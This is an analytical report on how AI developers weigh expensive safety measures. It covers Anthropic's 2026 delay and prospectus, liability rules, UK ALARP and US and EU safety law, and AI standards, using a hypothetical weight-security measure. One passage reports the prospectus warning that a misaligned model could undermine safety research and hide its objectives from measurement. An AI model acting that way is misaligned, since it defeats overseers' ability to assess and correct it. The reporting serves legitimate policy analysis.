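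Three months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. Amodei wrote that the company's next model would start pretraining, the first stage of training, in January instead of November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial, because leading American developers rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

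Anthropic used part of the delay for something very like measure B. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make it harder for hackers to steal the weights. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The latest move involved about 2% of the roughly 5,300 employees it had at the end of September. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research that would make later models more capable.

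Nobody has published the cost of the delay, but it can be roughly estimated. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would have raised sales by a tenth, a six-week delay in selling it would reduce revenue by nearly $800 million. The loss of profit would be smaller, and it would disappear if the company made up the time later in development.

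Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, questions whether the delay cost Anthropic anything. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. The post accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

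An earlier sacrifice may have been larger. Tech Trenches reports a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. These figures can't be combined with the staff numbers or the computing overhead into a total safety budget, because they measure different things in different months and only the staff count comes from outside the companies.

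### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares has to tell investors what might reduce its profits. Anthropic did so in the prospectus it made public on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its shares began trading on Nasdaq.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI and said some of its own people share this concern. It also warned that a misaligned model could undermine its safety research, because its models now do some of that research and write much of its code. As models get better at hiding their objectives, the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Investors in Anthropic therefore face the same measurement problem as the managers in the example, and the measurements may get worse as the danger grows.

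According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Its refusal to allow the US military all lawful uses of its models, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, led to a dispute with the government. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

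Thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic presented slowing development as something the whole industry should do together. It also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop more capable successors. That would give the company a strong commercial reason to pursue a development that Amodei considers among the most dangerous if humans don't oversee it.

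Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some freedom to spend money on other people's safety. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the owners' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the public benefit named in its charter. If the developer in the example were also a public benefit corporation, its directors could approve measure B at a likelihood of 1 in 1,000, even though the owners would lose $350 million a year. But the law does not require them to approve it, and only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the outsiders who might be harmed, can sue to enforce the balance.

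Control of the votes matters at least as much. According to thezvi, a single special share gives Anthropic's founders, voting as a group, 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors who will form a majority of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Ordinary shareholders would therefore find it equally hard to stop the founders from funding an unprofitable safety measure or to make them fund one.

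### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the public document that sets out which safeguards it needs for more capable models. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, with exceptions that depended on other developers. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor. In the version in force from October 2024, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company will no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it does not have a significant lead over a competitor.

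Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could leave the world less safe. If the more careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence and their ability to study the most advanced models. The same reasoning applies in the race model above, where a developer that stays out does not prevent the disaster.

The argument is stronger for some mitigations than for others. A pause in training achieves little if a rival soon trains an equally dangerous model, but a safeguard on a company's own model still reduces the danger from that model. Measure B falls between these cases because thieves who fail against one developer may try another. If half of the thefts it blocked happened instead at a rival with equally capable weights, its benefit to society would halve, and the break-even chance of theft would rise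 from 0.08% to 0.16%. The measure would still be worth funding if the chance of theft were 1 in 500, or 0.2%.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November shows that a company can still slow down without promising to. But if a developer promises to stop under stated conditions, rivals can plan around that and perhaps accept the same conditions. A voluntary delay gives them less reason to hold back, because the developer can shorten it whenever a competitor gets close. The old policy was not fully binding either, since it contained exceptions and Anthropic was able to rewrite it.

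### Whether safety measures serve the developers' interests

Critics see the delays and warnings as good business. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of frightening governments into writing rules that suited it. Chinese state media reacted similarly to Amodei's first essay on slowing down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times describing the essay as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

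Large American AI companies have a commercial motive to support expensive safety rules, because if the rules applied to everyone, these companies could afford them more easily than new competitors could. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla that freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. The downloadable models are also cheaper to run. Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slowdown suspicious, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

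Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, ABC News reports. Tech Trenches, otherwise scornful of the delay, cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. The rise is therefore poor evidence that safety pays, though it suggests that the delay did not alarm investors much.

Several people who raise the conflict of interest also think the companies are sincere. Von Thun says many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held", and Loke believes they have both safety concerns and commercial anxieties. Albergotti (2025) rejects Sacks's accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and sees a real disagreement about what the technology will become. Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.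 Thezvi thinks the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes does not.

Who pays for measure B matters more than the motives behind it. If the developer protects its own weights at its own expense, the public benefits even if the company also hopes for good publicity. A rule requiring every developer to buy the same protection needs more scrutiny, because it could both reduce the danger and shut out competitors. The useful evidence about such a rule is how much risk it removes and whether a smaller company could meet it more cheaply, neither of which depends on a chief executive's sincerity.

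### How far liability can narrow the gap

Lawmakers could give developers a financial reason to fund unprofitable mitigations by making them liable for the harm they cause. How well this works depends partly on the kind of liability.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm from a theft no matter how careful it was. Measure B halves the chance of having to pay, and the owners break even at a 0.8% chance of theft, as before. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would count measure B as reasonable care, buying it removes the liability altogether instead of halving it. Leaving aside the owners' other losses, the measure's expected saving is the chance of theft times the full $100 billion, so they break even at 0.4%. In Shavell's model, too, a negligence rule can lead companies to take proper care even when their assets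 are somewhat smaller than the harm.

Negligence therefore closes part of the gap, but victims of a theft that happens despite measure B would receive nothing. After a theft, the court would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have spent $400 million when some experts put the risk at 1 in 100,000. The developer's lawyers would call those experts as witnesses and argue that the thief caused the harm. The victims would have to prove that the harm came from the stolen model.

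Lawmakers could also increase the amount that victims can collect by requiring developers to hold more capital or buy insurance, though insurers do not sell enough cover to pay for anything near the harm in the example. Another option is to make developers help pay for harm that any one of them causes. US nuclear operators share the cost of a serious accident through an industry pool, but the law caps their combined liability at about $16 billion.

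Suppose ten developers worth $100 billion each had to cover one another's catastrophes in full. The developer in the example could still lose only its own $100 billion, so its incentive would not change. But the other nine could lose $900 billion between them. At a likelihood of 1 in 1,000, measure B would save them $450 million a year, more than it costs, so they would have good reason to insist on it or even pay for it. They would need to inspect a competitor's security to know whether the measure worked, and competition authorities might worry about what else the companies discussed. A disaster that ruined all ten would leave nobody to take over their safety work.

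*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes a way to collect some of the money before a catastrophe. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse, courts would award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Suppose there are 100 minor thefts of weights for every theft that does $1 trillion of harm, and the developer could never pay $900 billion of that trillion. A court would divide the $900 billion among the 100 minor thefts, adding $9 billion to the damages for each. The developer could afford that, and would then have reason to treat each theft as seriously as society does.

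To set the right penalty, the court needs to know how often a minor theft could have become a catastrophe, but there is no record from which to work this out. If the true figure were 1,000 instead of 100, the correct addition would be $900 million, and the court would have charged the developer ten times too much.

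## How other safety laws treat the cost of mitigation

Safety laws require companies to take specific precautions before a disaster, whereas liability makes them pay afterwards. Lawmakers regulating other industries have had to decide when a company may refuse a precaution because of its cost. Some laws allow an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, while others require precautions regardless of cost.

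### Plain cost–benefit balancing

The most permissive laws require a precaution only if it is worth at least what it costs. Under the US Flood Control Act of 1936, for example, the federal government should improve waterways if the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceed the costs. Because this test counts benefits to outsiders in full, it is much stricter than requiring only measures that pay for themselves for whoever funds them.

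The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 applies a similar test to private companies by allowing safety standards only against "unreasonable" risks. According to a congressional report that the US Supreme Court cited in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the regulator decides whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the probability and severity of an injury against the effect of a standard on the product's usefulness, cost and availability.

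A federal appeals court applied the test to swimming pool slides in *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1978). A few people had been paralysed after sliding head first into shallow water, so the Commission required warning signs on slides and chains across some of the ladders. The court struck down both requirements. It put the risk of paralysis at about 1 in 10 million, lower than the risk of being killed by lightning, and found little evidence that people would follow the signs.

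Under this test, the law would require measure B if the chance of theft exceeded 0.08% a year, the measure's break-even point. Two of the four equally credible experts gave estimates above that.

A 1978 US law requires offshore drillers to use the best and safest technology that is economically feasible, unless the extra benefits are "clearly insufficient to justify" the extra cost. This slightly favors safety, because drillers must still use the technology when its costs and benefits are close.

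### Edwards and the British rule

British law favours safety much more strongly. Companies must reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

The "reasonably practicable" test comes from a lawsuit over a death in a coal mine. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* describes how a Mr Edwards died when an underground roadway collapsed on him. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive.

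The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every roadway secure. According to CASCAIDr's case summary *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. In the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment, Lord Justice Asquith said this meant weighing the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner had to show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the sacrifice far outweighing the risk. The Coal Board had not shown this, so the widow who sued it won her case.

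Edwards was a civil injury claim, and SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the case predates the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. But the Act uses the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", and makes an accused company prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, still applies the Edwards test.

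HSE tells its inspectors to ignore whether a company can afford a precaution. A start-up worth $1 billion would therefore face the same test for measure B as a developer worth $100 billion. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and almost as safe.

A company can count the cost of installing and running a safeguard, including any lasting loss of production, but must subtract any savings. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* also distinguishes lost production from delayed production. If an oil platform stops for repairs, the company can still sell the oil later, so it may count little more than the interest on the delayed income. An AI developer that postponed a training run could likewise claim only the sales it lost permanently, for example to a rival.

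### Three regions of risk

Some risks are too high for a company to justify by any comparison of costs and benefits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into three regions:

- Unacceptable: the activity must stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it.
- Tolerable: the activity may continue if the company has reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.
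- Broadly acceptable: the risk is so low that HSE would not usually ask for more, although the company must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

HSE attaches numbers to the boundaries for risks of death. These tolerability limits are guidelines, and HSE allows for exceptions.

| Event | Yearly chance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable above this level |
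| Death of a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable above this level |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | Unacceptable above this level |
| Death of any particular person | 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable below this level |

The limits for individuals seldom make a difference because the risks in most industries are far below them. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work. The limit for accidents that kill 50 people came from a political judgment about Canvey Island, an area of oil and chemical plants on the Thames. After safety improvements there, ministers decided the remaining risk to the surrounding population was just tolerable.

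Limits on individual risk can miss a catastrophe whose deaths are spread over a whole country. Suppose the $1 trillion of harm from the theft of the developer's weights consisted of 100,000 deaths in a country of 340 million people. At the highest expert estimate, a 1 in 100 chance of theft, each resident would have a 1 in 340,000 chance of dying from it in a given year, far below the limit for members of the public. But the chance of the theft would be 50 times the limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and the theft would cause 2,000 times as many deaths.

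Measure B would reduce the chance to 1 in 200, which is still 25 times the limit. HSE warns that its limit for large accidents may not suit hazards unlike industrial sites, so a regulator applying it to AI would first have to decide how the limit should change with the number of deaths. If the limit were inversely proportional to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 10 million a year for 100,000 deaths, a hundredth of the most optimistic expert's estimate. The developer could then keep the weights only if it found much stronger protection.

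### How much disproportion is gross

In the tolerable region, a company needs to know how many times greater than the benefits the costs can be before they are grossly disproportionate. This multiple is called the disproportion factor. HSE has no fixed formula, but its nuclear inspectors start from the factors it gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

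HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. The expected harm over the plant's 25-year life is £9,283, with each death valued at about £1.3 million in 2003 prices. Multiplying this by a factor of 10 means it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. A company that wants to use a smaller factor must justify it.

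The same calculation for measure B multiplies its benefit by the factor before comparing it with the $400 million cost.

| Disproportion factor | Chance of theft above which measure B is compulsory |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain balancing) | 0.08% a year, or 1 in 1,250 |
| 2 | 0.04% a year, or 1 in 2,500 |
| 3 | 0.027% a year, or 1 in 3,750 |
| 10 | 0.008% a year, or 1 in 12,500 |

With a factor of 10, three of the four equally credible experts' estimates would make the measure compulsory. The fourth, a chance of 1 in 100,000, would let the developer refuse, because the cost would be 80 times the benefit.

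Even that estimate might not be enough, because HSE expects a company that rejects a safeguard to check how the result changes with its assumptions. For example, if an important input could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost that exceeds the permitted multiple by less than a factor of three is not a convincing reason to reject the safeguard, unless the company has already used worst-case assumptions. At the lowest estimate of the chance of theft, Measure B costs eight times the permitted multiple, but the true chance could be a thousand times higher.

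A developer that assumed the worst would have to use the 1 in 100 estimate, at which measure B prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year. The developer could then refuse the measure only if it cost more than $50 billion a year, half the company's value. A court might not apply HSE's advice so strictly when the estimates vary so widely. If it did, ALARP would come close to a duty regardless of cost, because the company has to prove its case and nobody can rule out the high estimate.

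Most ALARP decisions don't involve such calculations. Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with established good practice, such as fitting a guard to a dangerous machine. A company cannot use a cost–benefit analysis to avoid good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective. Companies facing new hazards have less established practice to follow, so decisions about those hazards depend more on the disputed numbers.

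Britain is reconsidering how strictly to apply the rule to nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), a review commissioned by the prime minister, complained in its interim report that current interpretations of "reasonably practicable" encouraged risk aversion and added cost and delay. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), recommended that the government, not individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. In March 2026, the government supported all 47 of the review's recommendations, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026).

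Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government will define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. If the definition set the factor at 2 instead of 10, a measure like B would become compulsory only once the chance of theft reached 0.04% a year, instead of 0.008%.

### The cotton dust case

Under a stricter rule, regulators consider only whether the industry can meet a requirement, not whether the benefits justify the costs. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires limits on toxic substances that protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". The Supreme Court interpreted this phrase in *American Textile*, a case about cotton dust.

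Breathing cotton dust over many years can cause byssinosis, or brown lung disease. At least 35,000 current and former cotton mill workers, about 1 in 12, had its most disabling form. In 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited cotton dust in yarn manufacturing to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. It expected about 13% of workers to have at least mild symptoms at that level, compared with 25% at the 500 micrograms that the industry proposed. Trade unions wanted a limit of 100 micrograms, but OSHA found that the industry was not technically able to meet it.

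OSHA put the total cost of compliance at $656.5 million. The industry argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between this cost and the benefits. The Court disagreed because "feasible" means "capable of being done". Congress had already decided how to weigh costs against benefits by placing workers' health above every consideration except those that made protection unachievable.

A feasible limit may still put some companies out of business. OSHA found that some marginal employers might close but the industry as a whole could afford the rule. The Court accepted that finding and did not decide whether a limit that threatened a whole industry's long-term profits could be feasible.

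Measure B would pass this test easily if developers worth $100 billion dominated the industry, since it would cost each of them 0.4% of its value a year. A start-up worth $1 billion could not pay $400 million a year, but its closure would not make the rule infeasible. The dispute over whether the figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 would no longer matter, because the test does not require the benefit to match the cost.

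The likelihood would still matter at an earlier stage. In a 1980 case on benzene, four of the Court's justices concluded that OSHA must first find a significant risk. They said a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death significant, but a 1 in a billion chance clearly was not. Between those figures, OSHA would have to use its judgment. For cotton dust, OSHA had good data showing that symptoms rose steadily with exposure, but a regulator would have no such data for the theft of model weights.

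The cotton industry also objected that ignoring the balance of costs and benefits could waste money that would save more workers if spent on other hazards. The Court replied that this concern fell under other parts of the Act, such as the provisions about which hazards OSHA should regulate first. That reply resolves the legal objection, but the economic problem remains, since a developer that had to buy every feasible protection for its model weights might have less left to spend on protection against biological weapons.

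### Air quality standards

The US Clean Air Act goes further by excluding cost from the decision on how clean the air must be. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common pollutants at levels that protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety".

In 1997, the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. It estimated that fully meeting the ozone limit would cost $9.6 billion a year, and that the benefits that it could price were worth $1.5 billion to $8.5 billion. The limit would have failed a cost–benefit test based on those figures. Trucking companies and other businesses sued, arguing that the EPA should have considered the cost.

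In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected industry groups' argument that the EPA should consider costs when it sets national air quality standards under the Clean Air Act. Justice Scalia noted that other parts of the Act expressly allow the EPA to consider costs. He thought it implausible that Congress had also granted such an important power for these standards through vague phrases about public health.

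The duty still has a limit, because the Act calls for standards that are "requisite" to protect health, which the Court took to mean no stricter than necessary. In a separate opinion, Justice Breyer added that the EPA did not have to eliminate every risk, however slight, and could consider how serious a health effect was and how many people it affected. Without a limit, the EPA might have to ban most industry, since ozone and fine particles may do some harm even at very low concentrations.

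States can also consider cost once the EPA has set the target. Each state draws up a plan to meet it and can choose cheaper reductions before expensive ones. A state might require filters at a few large power stations instead of new engines in thousands of lorries. It may not relax the target, even if the cheapest plan is expensive.

### Adequate protection in nuclear law

US nuclear law requires a certain level of safety regardless of cost and allows cost to be considered only for improvements beyond that level. The Atomic Energy Act requires plants to provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides what is adequate and can also order further improvements.

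In 1985, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule that made it consider costs when deciding whether to order changes to existing nuclear plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the rule in court. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC must not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may weigh costs when it considers requiring more than that. The court struck down the rule because it didn't make this distinction clear. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

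After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the NRC ordered American plants in 2012 to prepare backup equipment that could cool their reactors if an extreme event cut off power. Under the rewritten rule, the NRC did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs, because it judged that the equipment was necessary for adequate protection. To require an improvement beyond adequate protection, it must normally find that the improvement would make the public substantially safer and that the gain justifies the expense.

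Adequate protection doesn't mean zero risk, and the Act sets no number for it. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the NRC uses thresholds of 1 in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core and 1 in 1 million for a large release of radiation. These thresholds guide the NRC's decisions, but meeting them does not by itself establish that protection is adequate.

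Suppose a law for AI defined adequate protection as a yearly chance of theft no higher than 1 in 1,000. If the developer's actual risk were 1 in 100, it would have to adopt measure B and then do more, because measure B alone would only reduce the risk to 1 in 200. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the developer would already meet the standard. Measure B would then cost $400 million to prevent $50 million of expected harm, and the regulator could not require it.

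### Medical devices and "as far as possible"

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The guidance in its 2007 edition discussed the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") approach and allowed manufacturers to consider whether a safeguard would make a device uneconomic. European directives, however, required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". Manufacturers spent several years arguing over this duty, which seemed to have no limit.

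A European edition in 2012 kept the main text but added annexes listing seven differences between the standard and the directives. According to the annexes, "as far as possible" meant that manufacturers could not take economic considerations into account. They also could not ignore negligible risks, stop adding safeguards once a risk seemed acceptable, or count a warning in the instructions as a reduction in risk. The annexes mattered because a company that followed a recognised European standard could presume it met the legal requirements the standard covered.

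Manufacturers objected that they would never know when to stop adding safeguards. An engineer can almost always add another alarm, sensor or backup battery to an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream. Each addition might make some failure slightly less likely. But a pump with three batteries could be too heavy to move with a patient, and nurses might start to ignore the alarms if there are too many.

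They also warned that expensive safeguards could harm patients if hospitals could afford fewer devices. The preamble to the main directive on medical devices supported their argument about cost, since it said that references to reducing risk should take account of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of health protection. Critics could therefore argue that the annexes were stricter than the law they were supposed to explain.

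In 2014, a group of the organisations that certify devices in Europe published a compromise. Manufacturers could stop adding safeguards when more would no longer improve safety, but they still could not reject a safeguard because of its cost.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then defined the disputed phrase as requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The infusion pump's maker can therefore leave out a third battery if the extra weight would harm patients more than the battery would protect them, but it can't leave out a better sensor just because the sensor would reduce its profits. If the maker argues that the sensor would make the pump unaffordable, it has to show that patients would lose treatment.

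The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 let each manufacturer's policy set the approach to reducing risk, as long as the policy complied with the law where the device was sold. Its examples include both "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and the wording of the EU regulation. The standard no longer had to specify whether cost could excuse a manufacturer from reducing a risk further, because each country's law could do so.

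The EU's definition works well for most devices because the patient who bears the risk also receives the benefit. With the developer's model, customers would receive the benefits, but most of the victims if the model were stolen would be other people. A regulator would therefore have to decide how to weigh one group's gains against another's losses.

### Who has to prove what

These duties apply regardless of cost, but none requires zero risk. Each has some other limit, which the table compares with those of the more permissive rules.

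| Rule | What limits the duty | Who must prove the main point |
|---|---|---|
| Pool slides | The cost of the rule exceeds its benefit | The regulator |
| ALARP | The cost is grossly disproportionate | The company |
| Cotton dust | The industry could not comply and survive | The regulator |
| Air quality | Public health needs no stricter standard | The regulator |
| Adequate protection | The plant is safe enough, though not free of risk | The company, when it applies for a licence |
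| EU medical devices | More safeguards would worsen the balance of benefit and risk | The company, before it sells the device |

Behrens and Özcan studied nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that governments commonly define an acceptable level of risk and require companies to show they meet it. The cases in the table suggest that who bears the burden of proof depends more on the type of decision than on how strictly the law treats cost. A regulator has to justify a new standard for a whole industry, as OSHA did for cotton dust, while a company has to prove its case when it needs permission to operate or sell, or defends itself after an accident. In nuclear law, an operator must show adequate protection to get a licence, but the NRC must justify requiring most improvements beyond that level.

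Good data can settle a dispute over a pump or a cotton mill, whichever side has the burden of proof. For measure B, the outcome could depend on which side has that burden. A developer that had to prove the chance of a theft was below 1 in 12,500 a year would probably fail, because it could not rule out the estimate of 1 in 100. A regulator that had to prove the chance was higher than 1 in 12,500 might also fail, because it could not rule out the estimate of 1 in 100,000.

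## What AI standards and laws say about costly mitigation

Few AI rules are as clear as those that let a nuclear regulator refuse an operator a licence, or a British court ask whether a precaution's cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the main AI standards and the state laws in California and New York, cost can be a permissible reason for the developer's finance director to reject measure B, the $400 million plan to protect the model weights. The EU's rules are stricter but leave much of the judgment to the developer.

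### Standards leave the decision to the organisation

ISO 31000 is the International Organization for Standardization's voluntary, general guidance on managing risk. The 2018 edition advises companies to balance the benefits of treating a risk against the cost and effort. It also advises them to look beyond economics and consider their obligations, their voluntary commitments and the views of the people affected.

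The 2009 edition of ISO 31000, a risk management standard, was more explicit than the 2018 edition that some risks can warrant treatment that is "not justifiable on economic grounds". It advised organisations to consider such risks and gave severe but rare risks as its example, a category that includes theft of an AI model's weights. ISO dropped that sentence in 2018.

A standard's definition of risk also affects which harms count. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which covers opportunities as well as dangers. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for product safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. If a theft kills strangers, their deaths count directly under Guide 51, but under ISO 31000 they count only to the extent that the developer has made strangers' safety one of its objectives.

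ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000 to AI. If no treatment reduces a risk to an acceptable level, it advises the organisation to weigh the remaining risk against the system's benefits. The developer would do this weighing itself and would receive many of the benefits.

Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023. The company must set its own criteria for acceptable risk and assess how its AI could affect individuals and society. Its managers must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains. An auditor can check that they did so, but the standard sets no maximum risk. In principle, the developer could be certified with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of theft, though a named manager would have to accept that risk.

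NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, comes closest to a rule without a cost exception. NIST advises that where a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. But NIST lets organisations decide how much risk they can tolerate, so a developer that considered the theft risk tolerable would have no reason under the framework to stop. NIST also asks organisations to consider the resources that managing a risk would need, and warns that trying to eliminate all risk can waste scarce resources.

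### "Technically feasible" in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be acceptable. The European Commission's 2021 draft had used "as far as possible", a phrase medical device makers had argued over for years. Two legal scholars, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, called the draft's test unworkable in 2023 and preferred one based on reasonableness, which would let providers consider cost.

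Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants, and retraining it for €2 million would halve the errors. The retraining is technically feasible, so on a plain reading of Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider cannot use the price as a reason to refuse. But the article applies only to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and it refers to an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. If the tool earned only €500,000 a year, the provider's lawyers would probably argue that the retraining was unreasonable.

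Courts are unlikely to settle the point soon. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### The EU code of practice

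Measure B would fall under a different part of the Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, their providers have had to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public, and to protect the models adequately against cyberattacks. They can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Providers that do not sign it must show compliance in another way.

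The code's safety and security chapter includes a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable:

1. The developer defines tiers for each systemic risk in advance. It bases them on what a model can do and may add estimates of the risk itself. It can use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.
2. It assesses the model against these criteria and adds a safety margin for uncertainty, including doubt about how well its safeguards work.
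3. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If a risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards, or restricts or withdraws the model, and then assesses the risk again.

None of these steps allows a developer to proceed with an unacceptable risk because a safeguard is too expensive. The safety margin also makes it harder to rely on the most convenient estimate. If the developer set the acceptable chance of theft at 1 in 10,000 a year and used a tenfold margin, it would need to show that the chance was at most 1 in 100,000, which only the most optimistic expert would support.

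Cost can still influence the criteria, because the developer writes them. If it set a limit of 1 in 500 with a twofold safety margin, it could accept a chance of 1 in 1,000 without measure B, even though the measure would save society more than it cost. The developer must justify its choice to the European Commission's AI Office, which can challenge it. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is more than measure B costs in a year.

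### Disclosure laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which mitigations they apply and how they protect unreleased model weights. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

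SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so a voluntary promise can become legally binding, but it sets no maximum level of risk or minimum amount of protection. If the developer had promised measure B, refusing it would break the law. The penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, far less than the $400 million saved unless a court counted many violations. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because its promises can be enforced, a developer that wants to avoid penalties has a reason to keep them vague.

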